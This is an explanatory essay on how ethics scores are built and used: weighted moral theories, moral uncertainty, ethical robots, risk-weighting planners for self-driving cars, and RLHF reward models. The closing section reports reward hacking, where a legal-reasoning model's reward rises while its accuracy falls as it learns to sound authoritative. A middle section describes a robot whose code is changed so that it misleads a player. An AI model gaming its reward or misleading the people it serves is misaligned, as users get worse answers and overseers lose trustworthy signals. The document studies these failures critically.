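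Finally, Aijaz and colleagues report only classification figures and never measure ethical competence independently. They expect the override to be the most ethical option because it enforces their moral verdicts, and they take the similar accuracy of EMS at θ = 1.0 as support. But two systems can be equally accurate and still make different decisions. On admissions, the override identifies 57 per cent of the applicants who should get a place, while EMS at θ = 1.0 identifies 28 per cent. On loans, even the accuracies differ by ten points. A better test would ask people who had no part in choosing the weights to judge a sample of decisions. The evaluation of the 2020 network did at least include how often it followed its own rules.

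None of this refutes the basic idea. A designer could correct the formula, make the scores depend on the network's decisions, and publish the weights and λ, which the results omit. Two of the designers, Aijaz and Goel, have since become more doubtful about single scores. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026), they and their colleagues call scalar and binary moral judgements insufficient.

### Weights as degrees of belief

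Even a corrected formula would need a reason for adding up theories that contradict one another. A weight of 0.8 on consequentialism could mean that consequences make up most of what matters morally, or that consequentialism is probably the correct theory. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right, use the second meaning and call the number a credence.

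In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for choosing it are, according to a given theory. To get its expected choiceworthiness, a person multiplies the figure from each theory by their credence in that theory and adds up the products. This is a weighted sum, but here there is an argument for using one, since people already handle uncertainty about facts this way. The argument doesn't require moral truths to be a matter of chance. The thousandth decimal digit of π isn't a matter of chance, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if that digit is 7.

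One alternative to weighting theories is to follow whichever seems most plausible. Suppose Sophie can save ten people by killing one. She has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which supports the killing, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it, so under this rule she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. The theory that forbids killing now has the highest credence, so she should not kill, even though both versions of utilitarianism still support it and she has learned nothing relevant to the case.

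Following a favourite theory also rules out compromise. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is fine if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. Option B seems the sensible choice, even though the person is certain it is wrong.

### Theories that use different units

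Expected choiceworthiness only makes sense if the theories' numbers are on the same scale, and usually nothing in the theories guarantees this. A theory can rank options and indicate that one gap between options is twice as large as another, but multiplying every number by ten changes neither the ranking nor the relative sizes of the gaps. In the earlier example, changing the rating for intention from −0.6 to −6 therefore makes no difference within deontology, provided its other ratings are also multiplied by ten. Yet the consequentialist score falls from +0.36 to −0.18.

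MacAskill and colleagues show that using a case on which two theories agree to set the exchange rate between them can fail, even when the theories are closely related. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose it values a life at the square root of its length in years, while utilitarianism counts the years. Giving nine more years to a 16-year-old is then worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian (√25 − √16). Giving nine more years to a 64-year-old is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but about 0.54 to the prioritarian (√73 − √64). The exchange rate is therefore 9 to 1 for the 16-year-old and about 17 to 1 for the 64-year-old.

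The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options as equally good under every theory, and the worst as equally bad. Suppose two theories with equal credence rate three options like this:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2, rescaled | Expected value, raw | Expected value, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 |

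Option C narrowly wins if the scores are taken at face value, because theory 2 uses bigger numbers, but option B wins easily after rescaling. The designers of EMS similarly normalise the applicants' features before adding them up, so EMS already assumes a way of comparing theories, though its designers don't defend it.

Equalising the ranges favours theories that put every option at one extreme or the other. Suppose the worst outcome under utilitarianism is 10 billion people living in agony, and every lie is the worst possible wrong under an absolutist theory. Lockhart's rule, applied across all possible decisions, makes one lie as bad as that agony. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that a person with 0.000001 per cent credence in the absolutist theory should then refuse to lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their own family.

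They prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how spread out a theory's ratings are. A theory that rates every option the same has no influence on the decision, so a theory's influence can be thought of as the distance between its ratings and a flat set. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Dividing each theory's ratings by their standard deviation therefore gives the theories equal influence before credences are applied.

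They recommend this only for theories that can't be compared, and they think some can. For example, two versions of utilitarianism might agree about everything except whether animals count. We would naturally suppose that both value a human life equally, and forcing their variances to match would destroy that agreement. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks comparison is never possible, but it doesn't help much with consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which disagree about far more than one issue.

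### Learning agents that vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested these ideas on agents that learn from rewards. The simplest design multiplies each theory's rewards by its credence and adds up the results, but this gives a theory whose rewards are measured in "micro-utils" far more influence than one whose rewards are measured in "utils". They also tried voting in small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer.

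Nash voting gives each theory a limited supply of votes for or against actions and trains each to use them to its own advantage. In a trolley problem with a single decision, both theories use all their votes, so the one with more credence wins however many people are on the track. Nash voting also misses compromises. In one test, the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or push a large man in front of it. Pushing was the best option under utilitarianism, and doing nothing was the best under deontology. Diverting the trolley was an acceptable second choice under both, but apart from minor glitches the agent never chose it.

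Under variance voting, the agent chose the compromise and responded to the number of people at risk. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people, the agent became more likely to leave the trolley alone, even though neither theory would ever pick doomsday. In a simplified calculation using their ratings, with five people on the track and only the two ordinary options, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. Adding doomsday raises that threshold to about 89 per cent. Variance voting divides each theory's ratings by their spread, and doomsday widens the utilitarian spread much more than the deontological one, so the utilitarian case for diverting the trolley counts for less.

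A designer could fix this case by deleting doomsday from the list, but harder cases have no such simple fix. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no deterministic voting system can satisfy three reasonable conditions together: no single theory determines the result, an option that every theory ranks below another never wins, and adding an unchosen option never changes the winner. Variance voting fails the third condition. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson adds that methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds at all plausible.

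### When one per cent decides

Comparing theories directly has its own risk, called fanaticism, in which a theory given very little credence can determine the decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a slightly harmful lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, under which the lie has a value of +9.99, and 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory under which lying is infinitely wrong. Because one per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, the expected value of lying is minus infinity, and Doug must let the ten people die.

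Fanaticism can be a problem even when the stakes are finite. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. It can see one person collapsed in the room on its right. Four people live in the room on its left, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism rates the left room −1 and the right room −2, because the robot can expect to save two people on the left. Deontology, to which the robot gives 1 per cent credence, condemns leaving a visible victim and rates the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000.

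- Left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- Right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right. With these ratings, deontology would determine the choice at any credence above about 0.011 per cent. Szabo and colleagues prove that this weakness is general, since a theory can dominate at any credence, however small, if its ratings are extreme enough.

One reply is to give fanatical theories no credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject this as overconfident, because serious philosophers have held such views. They add that the problem is worse than Doug's case suggests, because he should also have a little credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. The sum then has infinities on both sides and gives no answer. Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts leads to the same problem, for instance if there is a tiny chance that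 going to church earns an infinitely good afterlife. Whatever solves the problem there should solve it here. This is a fair defence of the philosophical theory, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to ship a robot before the problem is solved.

MacAskill and colleagues also suggest treating absolutism as a theory that only ranks options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. A voting rule could then combine it with other theories without infinities. Alternatively, Doug could question the exchange rate. The calculation assumes that a life has the same value under both theories, but he could instead assume that a lie is equally bad under both. Saving lives would then be almost worthless under absolutism, and the enormous stakes would fall under utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less natural, but Doug should still lie if his credence in it is at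 least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

Szabo and colleagues would combine the theories' ratings differently. For each option, a trimmed mean drops the most extreme ratings, up to a chosen share of credence. If the share is 10 per cent, the robot ignores deontology and goes left. The weighted median goes further and takes only the middle rating, and they prove that it is never fanatical. But under the median, a theory with more than half the credence always wins, however badly the other theories rate its choice. A robot with 51 per cent credence in utilitarianism would ignore every other theory. Szabo and colleagues lean towards moderate trimming, which still requires someone to decide how small a minority must be before the robot may ignore it.

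*Accounting for Context* (2026) addresses how credences in deontology and utilitarianism should depend on the situation. The agent normally follows rules, but calculates consequences in unfamiliar cases where no rule applies.

EMS avoids fanaticism in a cruder way. If every rating lies between −1 and +1 and deontology has a weight of 0.1, the worst possible breach of duty can lower the score by only 0.1. Under the consequentialist weights, a rating of +0.125 for consequences cancels it. Even a theory that implies infinite stakes can't dominate the score, but a user who believes that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences can't express that belief in it.

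## How does an ethics score choose an action for a robot or a car?

A lending program has only two options, granting the loan or refusing it. A robot or a car has to identify the actions it could take and predict what would probably happen after each one before it can score them. It has to repeat these steps every few moments because the situation keeps changing.

### A robot that helps with a shell game

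In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield describe a simple ethical layer for a robot. They imagine a shell game in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball while a swindler tries to mislead her. Her robot assistant has X-ray vision and can point out the right cup.

Their laboratory version uses two 60 cm tall humanoid Nao robots, and two spots on the floor in place of the cups. One robot stands in for the player and walks towards a spot without information about which is correct. The other robot, the assistant, has that information. Reaching the correct spot counts as a win and reaching the wrong one as a loss.

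About once a second, the assistant's ethical layer goes through four steps:

1. It lists five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left spot, walk to the right spot, point to the left spot, or point to the right spot.
2. It predicts where both robots would end up after each action. It infers the player's goal from the direction of walking, and it assumes that the player will always go where the assistant points.
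3. It gives each predicted outcome a score.
4. If the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 0.2, it makes the robot carry out the highest-scoring action.

The score is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the predicted final distance, in metres, between the player and the wrong spot. The number β = 10 controls how steep the curve is, and t = 0.25 is the distance at which the score is 0.5. If the player ends up on the wrong spot, d is 0 and the score is 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. At a distance of 1 metre, the score is 1/(1 + e^−7.5), which is above 0.99. Most of the change happens within half a metre of the wrong spot, so the score works almost like a yes-or-no test of whether the player loses.

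Suppose the spots are at least a metre apart and the player is walking towards the wrong one. Doing nothing scores 0.08, while pointing to the correct spot scores above 0.99 because the assistant predicts the player will change course. The difference is well over 0.2, so the assistant waves its arms and points. If the player is already heading for the correct spot, doing nothing and pointing lead to the same predicted result and the same score. The published method has no rule for breaking this tie, but in the trials the assistant left the player alone.

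Distance from the wrong spot is a proxy for winning, so a player who wandered out of the arena would score as well as one who won. This hardly matters with these five actions, but an assistant that could also push the player out of the arena might do so.

### One changed line

The ethical layer calculates the same score for the assistant, using the assistant's own distance from the wrong spot. One line of code then decides which score counts. Vanderelst and Winfield changed that line twice and left everything else alone:

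| Robot | Score it maximises | Player heading for the correct spot | Player heading for the wrong spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The player's | Leaves the player alone | Points to the correct spot |
| Selfish | Its own | Walks to the correct spot itself | Walks to the correct spot itself |
| Hostile | Minus the player's | Points to the wrong spot | Does nothing |

The hostile robot and the helpful one both rely on the prediction that the player will follow their pointing. Knowing how to influence someone is equally useful for helping and for cheating them, so most of the moral content in this design lies in the line that determines whose result matters and whether the robot should raise or lower it. A little lies elsewhere, such as in the list of actions. The hostile robot could mislead the player in this way only because somebody put "point to the wrong spot" on that list.

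The helpful robot's score covers only the player's result. If the swindler were an honest dealer, the robot would help the player cheat and its score would be just as high, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot is ethical. It also doesn't show that every ethical layer is so easy to reverse. The ethics encoder in the 2020 lending network, for example, has no such line to change.

Vanderelst and Winfield draw a stronger conclusion, that developing ethical robots without legislation will increase the risk of misuse. Their trials don't establish this. A manufacturer who wants a selfish robot needs good predictions anyway, and could develop them without first building an ethical robot. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They consider making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer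 or hacker. They conclude that preventing misuse is a job for regulators and lawmakers, and that people remain responsible for a robot's behaviour.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) summarises Winfield's trials of an earlier version with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. A robot on its way to a goal could save other e-pucks, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole by moving into their path. It always succeeded when one "person" was in danger, but with two it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. The results depended on sensor noise, who moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both, so a better score might not have helped much. The original proposal scored each outcome as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, so bumping into someone is right if it keeps them out of the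 hole. But if a designer adds these numbers across people, three collisions (12) count as worse than one fall (10).

### How a car estimates risk

A self-driving car makes moral choices of this kind long before any crash. Suppose it is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right puts the cyclist in more danger, while moving left does the same to the car's own passengers. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp designed a planner at the Technical University of Munich that distributes this risk deliberately. They describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

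Every tenth of a second, the planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, estimates how much danger each path creates for each road user, and follows the path with the lowest cost. Cost is an inverted ethics score, so lower is better.

It defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do:

R = p × H

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where the other road users are going and how uncertain that prediction is. Harm runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest possible injury. To estimate it, the planner first calculates how sharply each party's speed would change in the collision:

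Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

In this formula, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A curve fitted to American crash records then converts the change in speed into harm, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

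Geisslinger and colleagues leave age, sex and property damage out of the calculation. They also avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. A path's risk to each person is the highest value of p × H at any moment along it.

### A limit first, then a weighted sum

Before comparing costs, the planner sorts the paths into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are paths that are physically impossible, paths that would lead to a collision, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. The planner chooses from the highest level that contains any paths, so it exceeds the risk limit only when no path is valid. In that case it compares paths by risk alone and ignores comfort and speed.

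The limit can't be zero, because a car allowed no risk could never move. A later work, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), illustrates the limit's effect with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the planner overtakes, because the gain in speed outweighs the risk. With a limit of 0.0000001, it stays behind the scooter. The limit works only if the car looks far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, the car may pull out before it detects the danger of overtaking.

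The cost of a valid path is the sum of its costs for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost is itself a weighted sum:

J = wB·JB + wE·JE + wM·JM − wB·JR

- JB is the overall risk, averaged over all road users.
- JE is inequality, the average gap between the risks of any two road users.
- JM gives priority to the worst-off. It is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ.
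- JR is a discount for responsibility. If someone creates a danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, their risk counts for less in the overall total.

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough. The dissertation supports this with three invented choices, each between two options:

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Principle that alone would choose option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, none to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each | Overall risk (average 0.25 against 0.30) |
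| Certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, none to the other | Equality (gap of 0 against 0.01) |
| Certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each | Priority for the worst-off (0.6 against 1.0) |

The second choice is the clearest, because following equality alone would mean injuring two people as badly as possible to avoid giving one of them a slightly higher risk than the other. The third is less clear, because some people might reasonably accept certain moderate injuries to rule out the worst ones.

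The first printed version of Geisslinger and colleagues' responsibility discount contains a mistake. Each person has a responsibility value, r, between 0 and just under 1, and the planner subtracts r times that person's risk from the cost. They intended this to make the car less protective of people who create danger, without making it try to harm them. But the overall-risk term is divided by the number of road users, and the discount isn't. With four road users, each person's risk adds a quarter of its value to the cost. If one of them has an r of 0.5, the discount subtracts half of that person's risk, so putting them in more danger lowers the sum of these two terms. The dissertation fixes this by dividing the discount by the number of road users as well.

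### When equality changes the route

The effect of the weights is easiest to see when the score counts only overall risk and equality. Suppose a car can take one of two routes past two people. Route A gives them risks of 0.01 and 0.05, and route B gives each a risk of 0.035. The weight on overall risk is 1.

| Route | Overall risk (average) | Inequality (gap) | Cost with equality weight 0.10 | Cost with equality weight 0.15 |
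|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Route A's score is 0.03 + 0.04·wE, and route B's is 0.035 whatever the weight. The car takes the route with the lower score, so it switches from A to B when wE passes 0.125. Raising wE from 0.124 to 0.126 is therefore enough to move the car from A, which has less danger overall, to B, which is more equal.

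A larger weight on equality can also make the car choose a route that is worse for one person and better for nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose route C gives both people a risk of 0.05, which is higher than the first person's risk on route A and the same as the second person's. If overall risk and equality have equal weights, the total is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 for route A and 0.05 for route C, so the car chooses C because its total is lower. If the greatest possible harm is the same on both routes, this can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on overall risk. Raising the safer person's risk then reduces the inequality term by more than it increases the overall risk term.

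### Where the car's weights came from

Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations, which is within the range where levelling down occurs. They called these weights an example and didn't defend them. They thought the weights and the risk limit should come from a social consensus among road users, and that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones.

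For the dissertation, Geisslinger took weights from an online survey. Each of its nine questions offers two ways of distributing risk between two people. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unharmed. The second gives one person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 either way, so the answer shows whether the participant cares more about equality or about preventing the worst injury.

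Geisslinger had 247 participants after removing people who clicked through too fast. They were mostly German and mostly men, and the largest group was in their twenties. Their average weights were 0.53 for overall risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Equality counts for less than half as much as overall risk, so the planner avoids the levelling down described above. It would still choose route B over route A.

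A weighted sum could reproduce the answers of 80.6 per cent of participants without contradiction, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. This is good evidence that the three principles describe how these people answered simple questions about two people. But the participants disagreed widely about the weights, and Geisslinger accepts that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus.

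Moving the weights from the survey to the car also creates a problem, because the two treat the greatest harm differently. In the survey, it is used unchanged, so harms of 0.6 and 1.0 differ by 0.4. The planner raises it to the power γ, which Geisslinger set by experiment to bring that term into a range similar to the others. If γ were 10, a harm of 0.5 would add about 0.001 to JM instead of 0.5. A weight of 0.35 in the planner therefore represents a different trade-off from the one the participants made.

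The survey also omits what may be the most important trade-off, between safety and speed. In the simulations, a further weight sets how much the combined risk score counts against falling behind the target speed. Geisslinger set that weight by experiment too, as part of a baseline planner. Two cars with identical weights for overall risk, equality and the worst-off could therefore accept very different levels of danger to save time.

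### What happened in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planners in a simulator called CommonRoad, on 2,000 traffic scenarios from several countries. Some scenarios were recorded from real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared the equal-weights planner with a selfish one, which minimises only its own risk, and a standard one, which has no risk term. Across each planner's 100 highest risks, the equal-weights planner was about as safe for the car as the selfish one, and much safer for pedestrians and cyclists.

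Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and with each principle alone. The figures below are the total harm from all simulated crashes, on the scale where 1 is the greatest possible injury to one person. "Everyone else" includes pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | The car itself | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
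| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halves the total harm, since avoiding a crash usually protects both sides. But pedestrians and cyclists suffer more than twice as much harm under the selfish planner as under the survey weights. A carmaker in the European Union would have trouble defending that, because EU rules from 2022 forbid fully automated vehicles from ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.

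Geisslinger says that switching from the selfish planner to the survey weights shifts harm from vulnerable road users to the car. But in the table, people in other vehicles seem to bear more of the added harm than the car does. Their harm, calculated by subtracting pedestrians and cyclists from "everyone else", rose by 1.07, from 3.16 under the selfish planner to 4.23 under the survey weights. Harm to the car itself rose by 0.51.

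The results give little support to the particular survey weights. Compared with minimising overall risk alone, these weights reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 and increased total harm by 0.31. Both differences are smaller than one serious injury across 2,000 scenarios, so a single crash could have reversed them. Prioritising the worst-off did badly when used alone, even for pedestrians and cyclists. It ignores probability, so it can lead a car to avoid a very unlikely severe injury by accepting a much more likely one that is only slightly less severe.

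The risk limit made far more difference than the weights. Adding a limit of 0.00001 to the planner with the survey weights reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of 0.000001 raised it to 12.73, probably because the simulated drivers follow fixed paths and don't react to the car. If the car slows down or stops, the vehicle behind may drive into it. Because the simulated drivers don't react, the researchers also left the responsibility discount out of all these tests, so its effect is unknown.

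In most scenarios, the different planners choose paths that are hard to tell apart. In others, two principles favour positions for the car two seconds ahead that are more than 10 metres apart on average. A change of weights could go unnoticed for a long time and then make a large difference at one junction.

### Overtaking a cyclist

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) examines how weights affect an everyday decision. It starts from a real case in which a Tesla in self-driving mode stayed behind a slow cyclist because solid lines on the road prohibited overtaking, while a human driver broke the rule and overtook.

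In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on an otherwise empty road with a speed limit of 30 km/h. Each possible path gets three scores from 0 to 1, one each for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane. The driver doesn't want to be stuck behind the cyclist, and the cyclist wants plenty of room and doesn't want a car close behind for long. The final score is a weighted sum of the three.

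The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest. The small gap also scores highest when the driver gets most of the weight. The car chooses the large gap if the cyclist gets most of the weight, and stays behind if the policymaker does. Small changes in the weights can change which of these actions scores highest.

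Oddly, treating all three parties equally leads to the closest pass, and the formulas help to explain why. When the car is closer than the cyclist's safe distance, the cyclist's score is multiplied by e^(−0.2 × shortfall). If the distances are in metres, the multiplier is still 0.82 when the car is 1 metre too close and 0.67 when it is 2 metres too close. The score is also averaged over the whole manoeuvre, so if the car is 2 metres too close for one second out of ten and the cyclist's score is 1 for the rest, the average is 0.97. Geisslinger and colleagues use the most dangerous moment instead, which seems a better choice because a collision is no less serious when the rest of the manoeuvre is safe.

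The constant of 0.2 is a hidden weight. The policymaker's score falls at the same rate for each metre that the car strays from its lane, so a metre over the line counts about as much as a metre of the cyclist's safety. Someone could give the three parties equal weights without realising that this comparison was already built in.

Suryana and colleagues add a factor that lowers the score when the weights are uneven, to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. For any given set of weights, the factor multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same amount, so it doesn't change which path scores highest unless one party has no weight, in which case every path scores zero. A designer who gave the cyclist a weight of 0.01 would get low scores, but the car would choose the same path as it would without the factor.

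*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles about a similar case. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about traffic rules. This suggests that equal weights, though they can look neutral, are a poor summary of these experts' views. The interviews don't provide better weights, because the experts gave reasons rather than numbers.

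A sudden switch isn't a fault in itself, because a car can't half overtake and any method of choosing must change from one action to the other at some point. The two paths have equal scores at that point, so they are equally good by the designers' own measure, but which one the car takes may matter a great deal to the cyclist. Designers therefore need to check how close their chosen weights are to a switching point, and whether they would be willing to defend the actions on both sides of it.

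### Can the public argue with a formula?

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) responded to the Munich planner. According to Suryana and colleagues' summary of the criticism, such planners do not make clear how their designers chose the ethical principles, how the planners resolve conflicts between those principles, or how the resulting decisions fit with the law and social expectations.

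Geisslinger and colleagues had already argued that an explicit risk limit makes a car's behaviour more transparent and lets a society debate how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. They apply similar reasoning to the weights, which they leave for the public to settle, and they have released their code. This answers part of the criticism well, because the formula specifies exactly how the planner resolves a conflict. Anyone can use it to find that equal weights may lead to levelling down, and then object. This would be much harder to discover in a car driven entirely by a trained neural network.

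The dissertation also partly explains the choice of principles. Geisslinger considers ten and rejects several, including egoism, altruism and random choice. Egoism and altruism both depend on knowing which road user you are, whereas a fair rule should be acceptable to people who don't know what position they will be in. Random choice would sometimes make the car take a path that it has calculated to be worse.

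For a useful public debate, people would need to know not only the three survey weights but also the value of γ, the shape of the harm curve and how heavily lost time counts in the planner. They would also need to see what the car does when these change. Another limitation is that the survey asked participants what they preferred, not what they could accept. Geisslinger suggests that a future survey should propose a setting and ask people whether they could agree to it.

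## Do language models contain a single ethics score?

Anyone can look up the weights in the Munich planner's formula. Chatbot developers usually start from people's choices between pairs of answers and derive a single number from them without anyone setting a weight.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It reads a request and an answer and produces one number, r. The difference between two such numbers gives the prediction:

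P(A preferred) = σ(rA − rB), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

This is the same S-shaped curve that the shell-game robot used. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward does not change the predictions, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

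The size of a lead reflects how many people agreed, which can differ a lot from how much was at stake. If 95 out of 100 people prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, the lead that fits their choices is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If only 60 prefer the answer that doesn't deceive the user, the lead is about 0.4.

### Two faults, one reward

People who compare answers care about several things at once, such as whether an answer is helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a user asks about a mole that has changed shape. Answer A clearly advises seeing a doctor but cites a study that doesn't exist. Answer B is truthful but so vague that the user learns little. Suppose also that the reward model behaves as if helpfulness had a weight of 2, and honesty and harm avoidance had weights of 3 each:

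| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harm avoidance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, with an invented study | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 5.4 |
| B: truthful but vague | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 5.4 |

Training on this reward favours neither answer, and a developer who sees only 5.4 can't tell a lie from an evasion.

A real reward model is harder to inspect than this because it has no separate ratings or weights. It computes a number directly from text using a very large set of network parameters. Its learned trade-off may also vary, so that an invented fact lowers the score more in a medical answer than in a bedtime story. It therefore produces a single score, but without the fixed weighting that Geisslinger's car or Rossini's bank used.

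The reward model is also not part of the finished chatbot. In the standard set-up described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. After training, the developer could delete the reward model and the chatbot would still work.

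### What happens when training pushes too hard

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once someone starts aiming for it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this law to AI training.

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A model has three possible answers to a request, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, it gives each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. If only the third answer has that feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

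Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller λ means harder training:

| Training | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Gentle training helps because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly. Harder training pushes the model toward the rare answer that the reward overrates. The average reward rises in every row of the table, so a developer who watched only that column would not notice the problem.

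Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in language models in 2023, using a stronger reward model as the standard of true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews their work and later studies. The gap between the reward and true quality grows predictably as optimisation increases. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the one before.

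*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, its average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent. In a larger comparison of 320 examples before and after training, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. A reward for ethical answers could fail in a similar way, by teaching a model to sound conscientious.

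This decline doesn't always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Its summary of work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that training selects for.

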